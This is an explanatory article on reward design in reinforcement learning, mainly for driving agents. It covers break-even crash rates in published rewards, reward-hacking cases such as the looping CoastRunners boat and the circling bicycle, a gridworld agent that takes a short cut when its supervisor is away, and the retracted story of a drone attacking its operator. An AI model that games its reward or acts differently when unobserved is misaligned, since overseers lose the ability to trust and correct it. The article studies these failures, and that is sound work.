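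A reward function ranks the options even when the designers have no ranking, because any two expected returns are either equal or unequal. Comparing lists entry by entry also forces a ranking, and a richer state only adds more things to compare. However, the authority has to run some timetable and an agent has to take some action, so each must choose even without a ranking. The reward function does not record that the designers had no ranking, which might have been a reason to ask them. Abel and colleagues recommend staying open to other ways of describing goals. A non-exhaustive table by Abel and Ho lists eleven, eight of which can express more than a Markov reward can.

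### Abilities, maps and unknown places

Some missions concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal. For example, "Always keep enough charge to get back to the depot" requires the vehicle to be able to return, whether or not it does. For one known city, the designers could list every combination of place and charge from which the depot is out of reach, and penalise those, but closing a bridge would change the list. Skalse and Abate proved that a reward exists for every modal task in each particular environment, but that no single reward works in all environments, except in trivial cases. Giving the vehicle a clock wouldn't help, because the right reward depends on the map. Abel and colleagues similarly found that a set of acceptable policies can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no reward that works in both.

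Even where a reward exists, designers still have to find it. Ávila Pires and colleagues point out that once designers have identified the function $f$ they care about, the formula for the reward follows automatically. The difficult step is getting from a vague purpose to $f$. Designers often get this step wrong, as Knox and colleagues found when they examined published rewards for driving. All three rewards in the two-route example are easy to write down, but the axioms don't help a designer choose among them.

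## What does "get there quickly" leave out when it becomes a reward?

A passenger who asks a taxi driver to get to the station quickly doesn't need to tell the driver to stop at red lights, because the driver already knows to do that. A reward of $-1$ per minute penalises only the time taken, so designers have to add the rules that a driver would follow without being told.

Knox and colleagues list factors besides time and progress that can affect the worth of a drive, including collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle and the passengers' experience. They also list effects on people outside the vehicle, such as pedestrians, cyclists, people in other cars, the government that maintains the roads, and everyone affected by pollution. These people weigh the factors differently, and the right weights may differ between regions or even between two uses of the same car.

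### Leaving an item out

If comfort is missing from the reward, two drives that differ only in comfort have exactly the same return, so the agent has no reason to choose the more comfortable one. Knox and colleagues quote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei, Olah and others, which says that omitting an item "implicitly expresses indifference" to it.

An agent that is indifferent to comfort will give up any amount of it to save time, and drives rarely differ in comfort alone. Suppose a vehicle can save one second per trip by braking as late as possible at every junction. At a reward of $-1$ per minute, saving that second gains a sixtieth of a point and the passengers' fright doesn't affect the reward, so the agent brakes late. It would do the same to save a hundredth of a second, however frightened the passengers were.

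Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, measured effects of this kind in a driving simulator. They trained a single policy on many different rewards, drawing the weights at random for each run and including them in the policy's input, so that they could later change one weight at a time and see how the driving changed. With ordinary weights, the policy committed 0.62 comfort violations per run, such as braking or accelerating too hard. With the comfort weight at zero, it committed 5.12, and its average speed rose from 8.95 to 9.79 metres per second. Cutting the collision weight to a tenth raised the share of runs with an at-fault collision from 3.7% to 4.9%. This effect is fairly small, probably because a crash also ends the run and forfeits the reward for arriving.

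Leaving an item out of the reward does not always change what the agent does. When Distelzweig and colleagues cut the weight on staying aligned with the lane to about a fiftieth, alignment hardly changed, apparently because the other terms already kept the car straight. A missing item therefore does no harm if the rest of the reward happens to encourage the same behaviour, but designers may not know whether it does until they have trained the agent.

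### Eight checks

Knox and colleagues studied the rewards in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every such paper they could find from the leading robotics and machine learning venues when they began. They examined ten of the papers closely, usually with help from the people who wrote them. Those ten date from 2017 to 2020, so the results reflect practice in those years.

"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" presents eight checks that a designer can run on a reward function. A reward function that fails any of the first four is faulty, while failing one of the last four is only a warning.

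| Check | Sign of trouble | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Rewards for how to drive, not for what the drive achieves | Shaping in 13 of 19 papers; no safety guarantee in any of the 8 examined closely |
| Preference order | The return ranks two drives the opposite way from people | 7 of 9 rewards |
| Risk tolerance | Driving pays at a crash rate people would not accept | 9 of 9 rewards |
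| Learnable loopholes | A bad habit that raises the return | No catastrophic cases, one mild one |
| Missing items | The reward omits an outcome people care about | No count |
| Redundant items | The reward counts one outcome twice | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Designers adjust the reward until the agent drives well | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward, the discount factor, the length of a step or the rules for ending a run | 9 of 10 papers |

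The shaping rewards included penalties for changing lanes, leaving the centre of the lane and not steering straight. These are reasonable rules of thumb, but each is wrong in some situations. For instance, the lane-change penalty discourages a car from moving away from a swerving driver.

A penalty for using fuel can also discourage a useful manoeuvre, such as accelerating out of danger, but Knox and colleagues object only to the penalty for leaving the centre of the lane. They explain that people do care about fuel, so if the penalty has the right weight, the agent gives up other things to save fuel only when the exchange is worth it. Staying in the centre of the lane has no value for its own sake, so whatever the agent gives up to stay there is a loss. In the one loophole in the table, for example, a simulated racing car was rewarded for keeping to the middle of the track and learned to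 do so instead of taking the fastest line through the bends.

Designers can easily add redundant items to a reward by accident. A designer who penalises both collisions and repair bills penalises the same dented bumper twice. Deleting one penalty doesn't help, because only the collision penalty covers injuries and only the repair penalty covers ordinary wear.

### A crash or a parked car

The second check needs only two outcomes that everyone would rank the same way. Knox and colleagues chose a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and a car that stays parked. They could compute both returns for only nine of the ten rewards, because collisions appeared to be impossible in the tenth paper's task. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return than the parked car.

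The table below shows their figures for four of the rewards, from papers by Dosovitskiy, Liang, Toromanoff and Isele, each with colleagues.

| Reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Safe arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosovitskiy (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Liang (2018) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Toromanoff (2020) | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Isele (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

In the first three cases, the agent earns points throughout the drive, for speed or for distance covered, but loses points for a collision only once. Under Liang's reward, a car doing 60 km/h earns 60 points every tenth of a second and loses 100 for hitting another vehicle, which is less than it earns in two tenths of a second. Under Toromanoff's reward, the penalty for a crash equals the reward for a tenth of a second of perfect driving. These calculations leave out discounting, which would make the penalty count for even less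 because the crash comes after the driving that earns the points.

All nine rewards rank a safe arrival first, and a crash ends the run, so the agent loses whatever it would have earned in the second half. An agent that can drive safely therefore still has a reason to do so, and the fault doesn't mean that the agents were learning to crash on purpose. It matters when the agent can't drive safely, for example in thick fog or on sheet ice. A sensible person would then stay at home, but under seven of the nine rewards the agent earns more by setting off.

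### Kilometres per collision

Isele's reward passes the second check, since its return for the crash is lower than its return for staying parked. The third check asks how likely a crash has to be before staying parked becomes the better choice. The continuity axiom from the previous section guarantees that there is such a break-even point. If the car arrives safely with probability $p$ and otherwise crashes halfway, it lies where

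$$p\,G_{\text{arrive}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}} = G_{\text{parked}}$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{arrive}} - G_{\text{crash}}}$$

Isele and colleagues trained an agent to cross junctions, with a reward of $-0.01$ for each 0.2-second step, $-10$ for a collision and $+1$ for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps, so its return is $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$. A crash halfway has a return of $-10 - 0.1 = -10.1$, and staying put until the 20-second time limit has a return of $-1$. Driving and waiting therefore have the same expected return when the probability of crossing safely is $9.1 / 10.9 = 0.835$, so the agent does better by driving as long as it crashes in less than about one crossing in six.

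To compare this with human driving, Knox and colleagues convert it to distance. For every crash at the break-even point there are $p/(1-p)$ successful trips, plus the half trip that ended in the crash. If a full trip has length $L$, then

$$\text{distance per collision} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) L$$

For the junction, $p/(1-p)$ is about 5.06 and $L$ is about 20 metres, which gives a break-even rate of one collision every 110 metres. This figure is a little unfair to Isele and colleagues, because junctions are the dangerous part of driving and most of a real journey is easier. But even if a car met only one junction per kilometre and never crashed anywhere else, the break-even rate would be about one collision every six kilometres.

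The strictest of the nine rewards, from a system called LeTS-Drive, broke even at about one kilometre per collision. Knox and colleagues estimated the collision rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by taking the overall rate for that age group, which crashes most, and multiplying it by 37. LeTS-Drive's break-even rate was 2,000 times as high as that estimate. The estimate is rough and counts only collisions that the police recorded. Adding the unrecorded ones would narrow the gap but would be very unlikely to close it. One of the other eight rewards was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

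### Cars that never move

The obvious repair is a larger penalty for crashing. The break-even formula shows how large it would have to be. Rearranged, it becomes

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{arrive}} - G_{\text{parked}}}$$

In the junction task, the denominator is 1.8. To make driving worthwhile only for an agent that completes at least 100,000 crossings per crash, the designers would have to raise the collision penalty from 10 to about 180,000.

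Designers have a reason not to set the penalty this high, because an untrained agent crashes a lot. If it crashes in half its attempts, its average return with the original penalty is $-4.65$, already worse than the $-1$ for staying put. With a penalty of 180,000, the average is about $-90,000$. The agent may quickly learn to stay put, and then it gets no further practice at driving.

Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but don't think it justifies a lenient reward. How much leniency an agent needs depends on how well it currently drives. At a penalty of 10, a beginner that crashes half the time is still better off parked, while an agent that crashes in one crossing out of ten is better off driving. Designers would have to keep changing the penalty as the agent improved, even though what people want from a car stays the same. Knox and colleagues would rather decide on the true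 penalty in advance and help the learner in other ways. Designers could start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin training with a small collision penalty and raise it step by step to its true value.

This seems right in principle, but Knox and colleagues did not train an agent this way. They leave it to future work to show that an agent can learn from a reward that passes the first three checks.

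### Tuning by trial and error

All eight teams that described how they arrived at their rewards gave much the same account. They wrote down a weighted sum, trained an agent, watched how it drove, and adjusted the weights or terms until they were satisfied.

Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes, perhaps because these are easy to spot. If a car drives in circles to collect points, the designer sees it at once and changes the reward. But watching a car that drives fairly well doesn't reveal whether its reward makes driving worthwhile at one collision per kilometre or only at one per 100,000 kilometres. A lenient collision penalty also makes early training go better, so designers tuning the reward may well choose one.

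Designers who tune a reward by trial and error can also overfit it to the learning algorithm, the scenes and the often short training runs they used. Those conditions change when they train the final agent for longer, or when another team uses the reward somewhere else. If someone compares several algorithms on the tuned reward, the one used for the tuning has an unfair advantage.

Knox and colleagues allow two exceptions. Designers may tune shaping rewards by trial and error if they keep those rewards separate from the true reward. They may also change the true reward when they have learned something about what they want by observing an agent's behaviour. A designer who sees the vehicle in the park and realises that parks matter should change the reward to account for them.

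### Putting a price on each item

Tuning is tempting partly because the items come in different units, and nobody knows offhand how many minutes a scratched door is worth. Knox and colleagues suggest converting everything into money so the items can be added up.

Some items already have a price. Governments use a "value of statistical life", which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. The US Department of Transportation put it at 11.6 million dollars in 2020. If a passenger values an hour at 20 dollars, one death is equivalent to 580,000 hours, or about 35 million minutes. A designer who starts from $-1$ per minute could therefore set the penalty for a fatal crash at 35 million without watching any training runs.

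Other items are hard to price. The penalties for breaking the law, such as fines, time in court and time in prison, leave out the harm to everyone else. Passengers' experience is hard even to define. People can be frightened when a driver brakes late, even if the driver had seen the obstacle all along and there was no danger.

Even progress towards the destination is hard to measure well. The natural measure is the share of the route completed. By that measure, a taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway is as good as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the service that cancels, and so would most passengers.

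### Driving rewards since then

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) found many of the same problems a few years later, partly in the same papers. Nine of the papers reviewed left out comfort, and the rewards consistently ignored fuel and other costs. Most papers simply added the terms together. The simplest safety term was a fixed penalty for any collision, so a scrape at walking pace received the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Apart from the eight checks, Abouelazm and colleagues found no method for validating a driving reward, and they considered the checks hard to carry out by hand in realistic traffic.

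*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) is a larger survey, covering about 100 papers that use CARLA, a popular open-source driving simulator. Of the papers it lists by reward term, 72 penalise collisions and 59 reward keeping to a suitable speed. Only seven penalise traffic offences such as running a red light. Only four penalise jerk, the sudden changes in acceleration that throw passengers about, though about 20 penalise rough steering. The survey has no category for fuel or wear. Nearly 40 papers penalise straying from the middle of the lane or the planned path, so this kind of shaping remains common. The survey doesn't report the weights needed to calculate the break-even crash rates.

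Some recent work uses simpler rewards and much more training. *Beyond Policy Support* (Selim, Cipriani and Johansson, 2026) reports that CaRL, a 2025 system, combined a simple reward with training on a larger scale. Distelzweig and colleagues trained their policies for 100 billion steps, which took about 20 hours on eight graphics processors. With this much training, an agent can learn from rewards for little more than arriving and not crashing, so designers have less need for reward shaping.

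However, the penalties are still small. Distelzweig and colleagues use two fixed rewards. In the simpler one, arriving earns 1, staying parked earns 0, and a collision subtracts 0.5 plus a tenth of the speed in metres per second. A collision at 10 metres per second therefore subtracts 1.5, so driving scores better on average than staying parked if the agent succeeds on more than $1.5 / 2.5 = 60\%$ of trips. The more elaborate reward raises the penalty to 4 and this break-even rate to about 80%. Under both rewards, a crash scores lower than staying parked, which was true of only two of the nine older ones. But even under the stricter reward, an agent that crashes on nearly one trip in five still does better by driving.

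One of Distelzweig and colleagues' planners uses the learned policy only when a rule-based planner finds no acceptable route. It then simulates the policy's eight most likely actions and picks the best using a score, separate from the reward, that includes comfort and lane-keeping. This takes comfort and lane-keeping out of training, though someone still has to choose their weights in the score.

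The score used to compare planners also fails to distinguish a crash from staying parked, because a run scores zero if the car either causes a collision or doesn't reach its goal. An agent trained to maximise this score would have nothing to lose by setting off, whatever the risk.

### A reward from 2025

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, give their agent 25 points for reaching the destination. Hitting another vehicle costs 10 points, and hitting a pedestrian or cyclist or leaving the road costs 15. If a parked car gets 0, the break-even success rate for collisions with vehicles is

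$$p = \frac{0 - (-10)}{25 - (-10)} = \frac{10}{35} \approx 29\%$$

An agent that crashed into other vehicles on 70% of its trips would still earn slightly more reward than one that stayed parked. For collisions with pedestrians, the figure is 37.5%.

This calculation uses only the rewards for how a run ends, but the agent also earns rewards for speed and distance along the way. Driving at the desired speed is worth 0.7 per time step, and standing still is worth nothing. If the agent collects this reward at every simulator time step, a tenth of a second, then 1.5 seconds of driving offset the penalty for hitting a vehicle. The smaller reward for distance adds to the return, and a penalty for jerk reduces it. Unless the ride is very rough, crashing halfway through all but the shortest trips has a higher return than staying parked, so the reward fails the second check as well as the third.

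But Li and Okhrin intended the reward to work alongside a separate limit on risk. Their full method calculates a cost from the probability of a collision and the harm it would do, and trains the agent to keep the expected total below the limit. The cost includes the average risk to everyone on the road, how unequally that risk is spread, and the worst harm anyone might suffer. A fair test would have to examine the reward and the limit together.

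Li and Okhrin also trained an agent on the reward alone, and compared the agents in 75 recorded traffic scenes held back from training. On their risk scale, this agent imposed an average risk of 0.398 on other road users, the highest of any agent they tested. The agent trained with the strictest limit imposed an average risk of 0.071. Li and Okhrin used the same kind of risk estimate in training and testing, which favours the agents trained to reduce it. Still, the agent trained on the reward alone also crashed in two of the four scenes they describe in detail, while the agent trained with their full method crashed in none.

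## What have agents done when rewarded for speed or progress?

A break-even crash rate shows which behaviour a reward favours, but an agent may never come across that behaviour in training. Researchers who rewarded agents for speed or progress have seen a bicycle ride in circles, a boat leave its race for a lagoon, and simulated creatures fall over instead of walking.

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of machine learning systems that surprised their builders in *AI Finds A Way*. They divide reward hacking into two overlapping groups. In the first, the score is flawed, so the agent can follow the rules without doing what its designers intended. In the second, the score is reasonable but the environment is under-constrained, meaning that the simulator has a bug or lacks a rule, and the agent exploits this to avoid the task. Designers fix a flawed score by changing what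 earns reward, and an under-constrained environment by changing the environment itself.

### The bicycle

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The agent had to learn to stay upright and steer towards the goal at the same time. A beginner that keeps falling over hardly ever arrives, so they also rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal, but did not punish it for riding away.

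An agent rewarded for riding a bicycle towards a goal rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, quotes the researchers' explanation that the reward function encouraged exactly this. On each lap of a circle that doesn't enclose the goal, the bicycle gets closer to the goal by the circle's diameter and farther away by the same amount. If the reward is proportional to the distance gained, with no penalty for the distance lost, a circle with a radius of 50 metres earns the reward for 100 metres of progress on every lap.

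Circling also helped with the other half of the task, staying upright, because a bicycle is very stable on a circle of the right size. The agent could keep earning reward for progress indefinitely while circling.

### CoastRunners

In the best-known case, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an agent learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and none directly for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim, and included the game in an internal set of tests for racing.

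An agent playing a boat-racing game found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear some time after a boat hits them. It turned in a large circle, timed to hit each target just as the target reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track. Its score was on average 20% higher than that of human players, who were presumably trying to win the race.

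OpenAI adds that completing the course normally cannot produce such a high score. The agent therefore had no incentive to stop circling and race, however long it trained.

The fault in the scoring rule is hard to spot without also examining the map. Awarding points for targets along the route sounds like a fair measure of progress, and it might have been if each target had disappeared for good after one hit. Dharna and colleagues point out that the agent probably wouldn't have circled if the targets had been elsewhere or the track had lacked a lagoon.

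A programmer named Whidden wanted an agent to explore the world of the video game Pokémon Red, and measured its progress by rewarding it for reaching any screen that looked unlike the ones it had already seen. The agent soon left its starting room, but then stopped at a spot in the first town with animated water, flowers and people walking about. The animations kept producing slightly new screens, so standing there earned more reward than setting off for the next town. Whidden raised how different a screen had to be to count as new, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

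### A boat race on a grid

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) reduces the boat race to a puzzle small enough to check by hand. The boat moves one square at a time around a track of eight squares with a wall in the middle. Four of the squares have arrows pointing clockwise. The agent loses 1 point every step and earns 3 points when it enters an arrow square in the direction of the arrow. A second score, hidden from the agent, represents the true reward by counting clockwise movement around the track and subtracting anticlockwise movement.

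A full lap takes eight steps and enters four arrow squares, so it earns $4 \times 3 - 8 = 4$. Stepping on and off a single arrow square four times also takes eight steps and earns 4. The rewards arrive in the same order, 2 and then $-1$ repeatedly, so the two behaviours have equal returns under any discount factor. In a run of 100 steps, both earn 50. Racing gets the maximum hidden score, while stepping back and forth gets zero.

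Leike and colleagues trained two agents on the visible reward, one with an actor-critic method and one with an improved version of the deep Q-network. Both dithered. The reward did not favour dithering, but it gave the agents no reason to race, and going back and forth between two squares is probably easier to learn than a circuit of eight. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports the same outcome with a third learning algorithm: an agent trained on the visible reward finds the exploit by itself. When the researchers trained agents on the hidden score instead, the agents behaved well, so the learning algorithm was not to blame. (*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisits the same puzzles with agents built on language models.)

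Two of the other puzzles reward speed directly, with $-1$ for each step and 50 on arrival. In one, the short route crosses a square where the agent loses 30 points if a supervisor is present, which happens in half the runs. The designers want the agent to take the long route every time. In the other, the short route pushes a box into a position from which nobody can move it back. Both agents learned to take the short cut when the supervisor was away, and neither avoided trapping the box. The footpath through the park is the same kind of failure, because the reward did not account for the harm.

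Leike and colleagues built a loophole into each of these puzzles on purpose, so it isn't surprising that the agents found them. They also argue that faults in a reward function persist because the agent has no incentive to correct them. An agent driving a car loses reward when it skids on ice, so it has an incentive to learn to drive on ice, but a fault in its reward function doesn't lose it any reward.

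### Creatures that fell over

In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims bred simulated creatures to move across the ground. The creatures were made of connected blocks and controlled by simple neural networks. Sims used an evolutionary algorithm, which generates many candidates, scores them, and produces the next generation from the best. No creature had to learn during its life, and the score, called fitness, took the place of the return in reinforcement learning.

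*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that Sims measured each virtual creature's average speed over the ground during a life of ten simulated seconds, hoping that limbs or snake-like movement would evolve. Instead, the creatures grew tall and rigid, and fell over. Some somersaulted as they landed, which carried them further.

A tall creature can travel by falling over. Toppling moves its middle sideways by roughly half its height, without any coordination, so taller creatures move further. It stops once it has fallen, but that matters little in a ten-second test. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature collapse before the measurement began, so that only movement from a resting position counted.

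This case is hard to place in either of Dharna and colleagues' groups. Lehman and colleagues list it among badly specified scores, but Sims kept the score and changed the start of the simulation. Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between the groups fuzzy because the score and the environment define the task together.

Changing the score to close one loophole can open another. A later researcher, Krcah, bred creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most of the results were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres, but a few were tall towers that got a high score by standing still. Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block had started out lowest. Some of the new creatures did almost ten times as well. These were long poles with a few large blocks on top. They kicked off from the ground, fell head first and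 swung their feet into the air. Krcah learned this only by watching them, because the scores looked like a great improvement in jumping.

### Faults in the simulator

Other agents have travelled in ways that the laws of physics forbid. Lehman and colleagues describe several cases in which the score was sensible but the simulated world was not:

- Sims's swimming creatures twitched small body parts very fast. The simulator's approximate calculation of motion built up errors at high speed, and these errors pushed the creatures through the water at impossible speeds.
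- Soft robots evolved by Cheney and colleagues shrank to a few cells, because the simulator used longer time steps for smaller bodies. Between one step and the next, the robots sank slightly into the ground. The simulator then pushed them out again, and the resulting vibration carried them along.
- Robots in the video game NERO were supposed to learn to walk around walls. They developed a wiggle that let them walk straight up the walls instead.

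In 1997 Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design a controller for the cable that stops a plane as it lands on an aircraft carrier. The controller had to stop the plane quickly while putting little stress on the plane, the cable and the pilot. The algorithm found nearly perfect solutions almost at once, even for heavy bombers. These solutions applied a force that would have torn a real plane apart, but the number was too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress.

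Krakovna and colleagues argue that these cases matter outside the laboratory, even though the real world has no simulator bugs. In their view, the agent exploits a false assumption about the world, and designers make false assumptions about real tasks too. For instance, the designers of a system that manages city traffic might assume that the software controlling the roads has no security flaws, or never consider whether it does.

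### The drone that attacked its operator

In 2023 many people shared a story about a military drone that killed its human operator in a simulation because the operator was obstructing its mission. The drone in the story was meant to destroy missile sites, according to Fox News' *Air Force pushes back on claim that military AI drone sim killed operator*. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* traced the story to a talk by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit.

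No such simulation took place. On 2 June the society added a correction to its website in which Hamilton admitted he had misspoken. According to Mezha.Media, the correction describes the story as a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. Hamilton added that the Air Force had never run the experiment and wouldn't need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

The account of an agent attacking its operator may be plausible, but it does not describe an observed event. For an agent to learn this by trial and error, someone would have had to build a simulator that includes an operator and allows an attack that raises the agent's score. In the real cases, the researchers could state the reward and observe the agent's behaviour.

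### Why circling pays

A small example shows the problem that the bicycle and the CoastRunners boat share. A vehicle starts five steps from its goal on a straight road. It earns a reward of 1 for each step towards the goal, 0 for each step away, and 100 on arrival. The run ends on arrival or after 1,000 steps.

| Behaviour | Steps nearer | Steps away | Total reward | Total if a step away costs 1 |
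|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive straight to the goal | 5 | 0 | 105 | 105 |
| Shuttle back and forth for the whole run | 500 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Shuttle for 994 steps, then drive to the goal | 502 | 497 | 602 | 105 |

Even with a bonus of 100 for reaching the goal, shuttling earns almost five times as much as driving there. An agent that can see a clock earns even more by delaying its arrival until the last moment. A bonus of more than 495 would make driving straight to the goal better than shuttling for the whole run, but the agent with the clock would still delay its arrival. A longer run would require a larger bonus.

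The agent's choice also depends on the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.99$ per step, shuttling is worth about 50 and driving to the goal about 101, so the agent drives to the goal. At $\gamma = 0.999$, shuttling is worth about 316 and driving about 105, so it shuttles. The same reward can work well in one experiment and fail in another because of a setting many designers regard as a technical detail.

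This happens because the vehicle gets credit for progress but doesn't lose it when the progress is undone. Dharna and colleagues describe the same mistake in the computer game StarCraft II. Researchers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units, some of which have shields that regrow. The agents learned to leave these enemies alive, wait for the shields to recover, and damage them again.

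The last column of the table shows that subtracting 1 for each step away from the goal leaves an agent that shuttles back and forth with no net reward, because an equal loss cancels each gain. The agent still receives as much reward for arriving late as for arriving early, which discounting later rewards or adding a small penalty per step would correct.

### Rewards that cancel

Rewarding only arrival would also stop the circling, but Booth, Knox and colleagues note that such rare rewards are hard to learn from. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out how to add frequent rewards without changing which policy is best.

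The designer first gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, that says roughly how promising the state is. For a journey, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives its ordinary reward plus a shaping reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Without discounting, this is just the change in potential. In the example, a step from five squares away to four raises the potential from $-5$ to $-4$ and earns 1, and a step back costs 1. Over a trip through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the shaping rewards add up to

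$$[\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \dots + [\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_{T-1})] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and the total depends only on where the trip starts and ends. A loop ends where it started, so its total reward is exactly zero, whatever its shape or length. With this reward, the bicycle would have lost on one half of each circle whatever it gained on the other. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) start from the requirement that shaping rewards should sum to zero around any cycle, and introduce the potential as the general way to meet it.

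With discounting, the same cancellation leaves

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, the shaping reward for a single loop is no longer exactly zero. The first step away from the starting point and back earns about 0.1, but later loops earn less and less. A vehicle that shuttles for ever collects 5 in total from shaping, the same as one that drives straight to the goal. Circling therefore earns no more from shaping than any other behaviour, and the choice between the two depends only on the ordinary reward.

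The general proof, which Klassen sets out step by step, uses Bellman's condition for correct estimates. Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, and writing $\gamma\,\Phi(s')$ once with a plus and once with a minus on the right, gives

$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a) + F(s,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} \big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\right]$$

This is Bellman's condition again, for an agent that receives $R + F$ and whose estimates are $Q^* - \Phi$. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the best action stays the best. The value of any policy shifts in the same way, so a policy that is nearly optimal for the shaped reward is also nearly optimal for the original.

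Ng and colleagues also proved that if the rewards a designer adds for moving between states don't have this form, they will change the best policy in at least one environment. Such rewards might still be harmless in a particular environment, but the designer would have to know something about that environment to be sure.

### Conditions

The cancellation works only if the shaping reward uses the same discount factor as the agent. Klassen lists two more conditions for the case without discounting: every policy must eventually reach a final state, and the potential of that state must be zero.

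The condition on the final state is easy to overlook. Suppose a car sets off on a trip of 1,000 metres, and its potential is minus the number of metres remaining. If the car crashes halfway and the designer leaves the potential at $-500$, the shaping rewards add up to 500. A car that stays parked until time runs out gets 0. The designer has then rewarded crashing more than staying parked, a flaw much like those that Knox and colleagues found in published work on driving.

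If every ending has a potential of zero, a car collects 1,000 from shaping whether it crashes, ends up parked or arrives safely, and only the ordinary reward separates these outcomes. The guarantee depends on giving a car 500 points at the moment it crashes, odd as that looks. By the same rule, the shuttling vehicle in the table should receive 5 when its time runs out.

How much the method speeds up learning depends on the potential. The ideal potential would be the true value of each state, but if the designer knew those values, the agent would have little left to learn. Ng and colleagues used rough estimates. In one test, an agent had to cross a grid on which each move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. They estimated the number of steps remaining as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used the negative of this number as the potential.

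Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that for agents of the Q-learning type, this kind of shaping amounts to a choice of starting estimates. The agent begins with the designer's guess about how promising each state is, rather than with zeros, and experience then corrects the guess. This helps explain why the method is safe and why its effect is limited. In a test on a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based shaping made learning only marginally faster than ordinary shaping did, but was much less sensitive to the size of the shaping rewards. The theory would suggest this, since doubling a potential gives another valid potential.

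### Shaping a bad reward

Under the theorem, shaping preserves the best policy for the underlying reward, whether or not the designers want that policy. In the three-route example, the vehicle gets $-1$ per minute and ends up on the footpath through the park. If its designers add shaping with a potential of $-9$ at A and 0 at B, every route gains 9. The ring road goes from $-12$ to $-3$, the main street from $-9$ to 0 and the footpath from $-6$ to 3. The footpath still has the highest total, so the vehicle may learn faster, but it still learns to drive through the park.

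The bicycle's designers could have used the theorem directly, because they wanted the bicycle to reach the goal and only the extra reward for progress was at fault. Krakovna and colleagues describe the targets in CoastRunners as badly designed shaping too. But the agent's entire reward was the game's score, so adding a reward for progress that satisfied the theorem would have left circling in the lagoon as rewarding as before. The designers would first have had to replace the score with a reward for finishing the race. Sims's falling creatures did not go round in loops, and no kind of shaping would have helped with them.

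### How much the anecdotes show

All these cases come from simulations or games, and people chose them because they were striking. Lehman and colleagues selected what they call a "greatest hits" collection from 90 submissions, and Krakovna and colleagues had gathered about 60 examples by 2020. None of the collections counts the experiments in which an agent did what its designers wanted, so they can't show how often rewards for speed or progress go wrong. Lehman and colleagues say that a mismatch between the intended goal and the measured one is probably the most common kind of surprise in digital evolution, but that doesn't tell us how common it is across all experiments. OpenAI's article on CoastRunners says of imperfect but easily measured rewards that "often this works well".

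The evidence is also biased in the other direction because, as Lehman and colleagues explain, researchers usually treat such behaviour as a nuisance, fix the bug and leave it out of the published paper. The collections exist because so many of the stories had circulated only by word of mouth. Of the 26 accounts in *AI Finds A Way*, 16 were new. Subtler failures may be missing altogether, because they are harder to notice than a boat on fire and may take statistics to detect.

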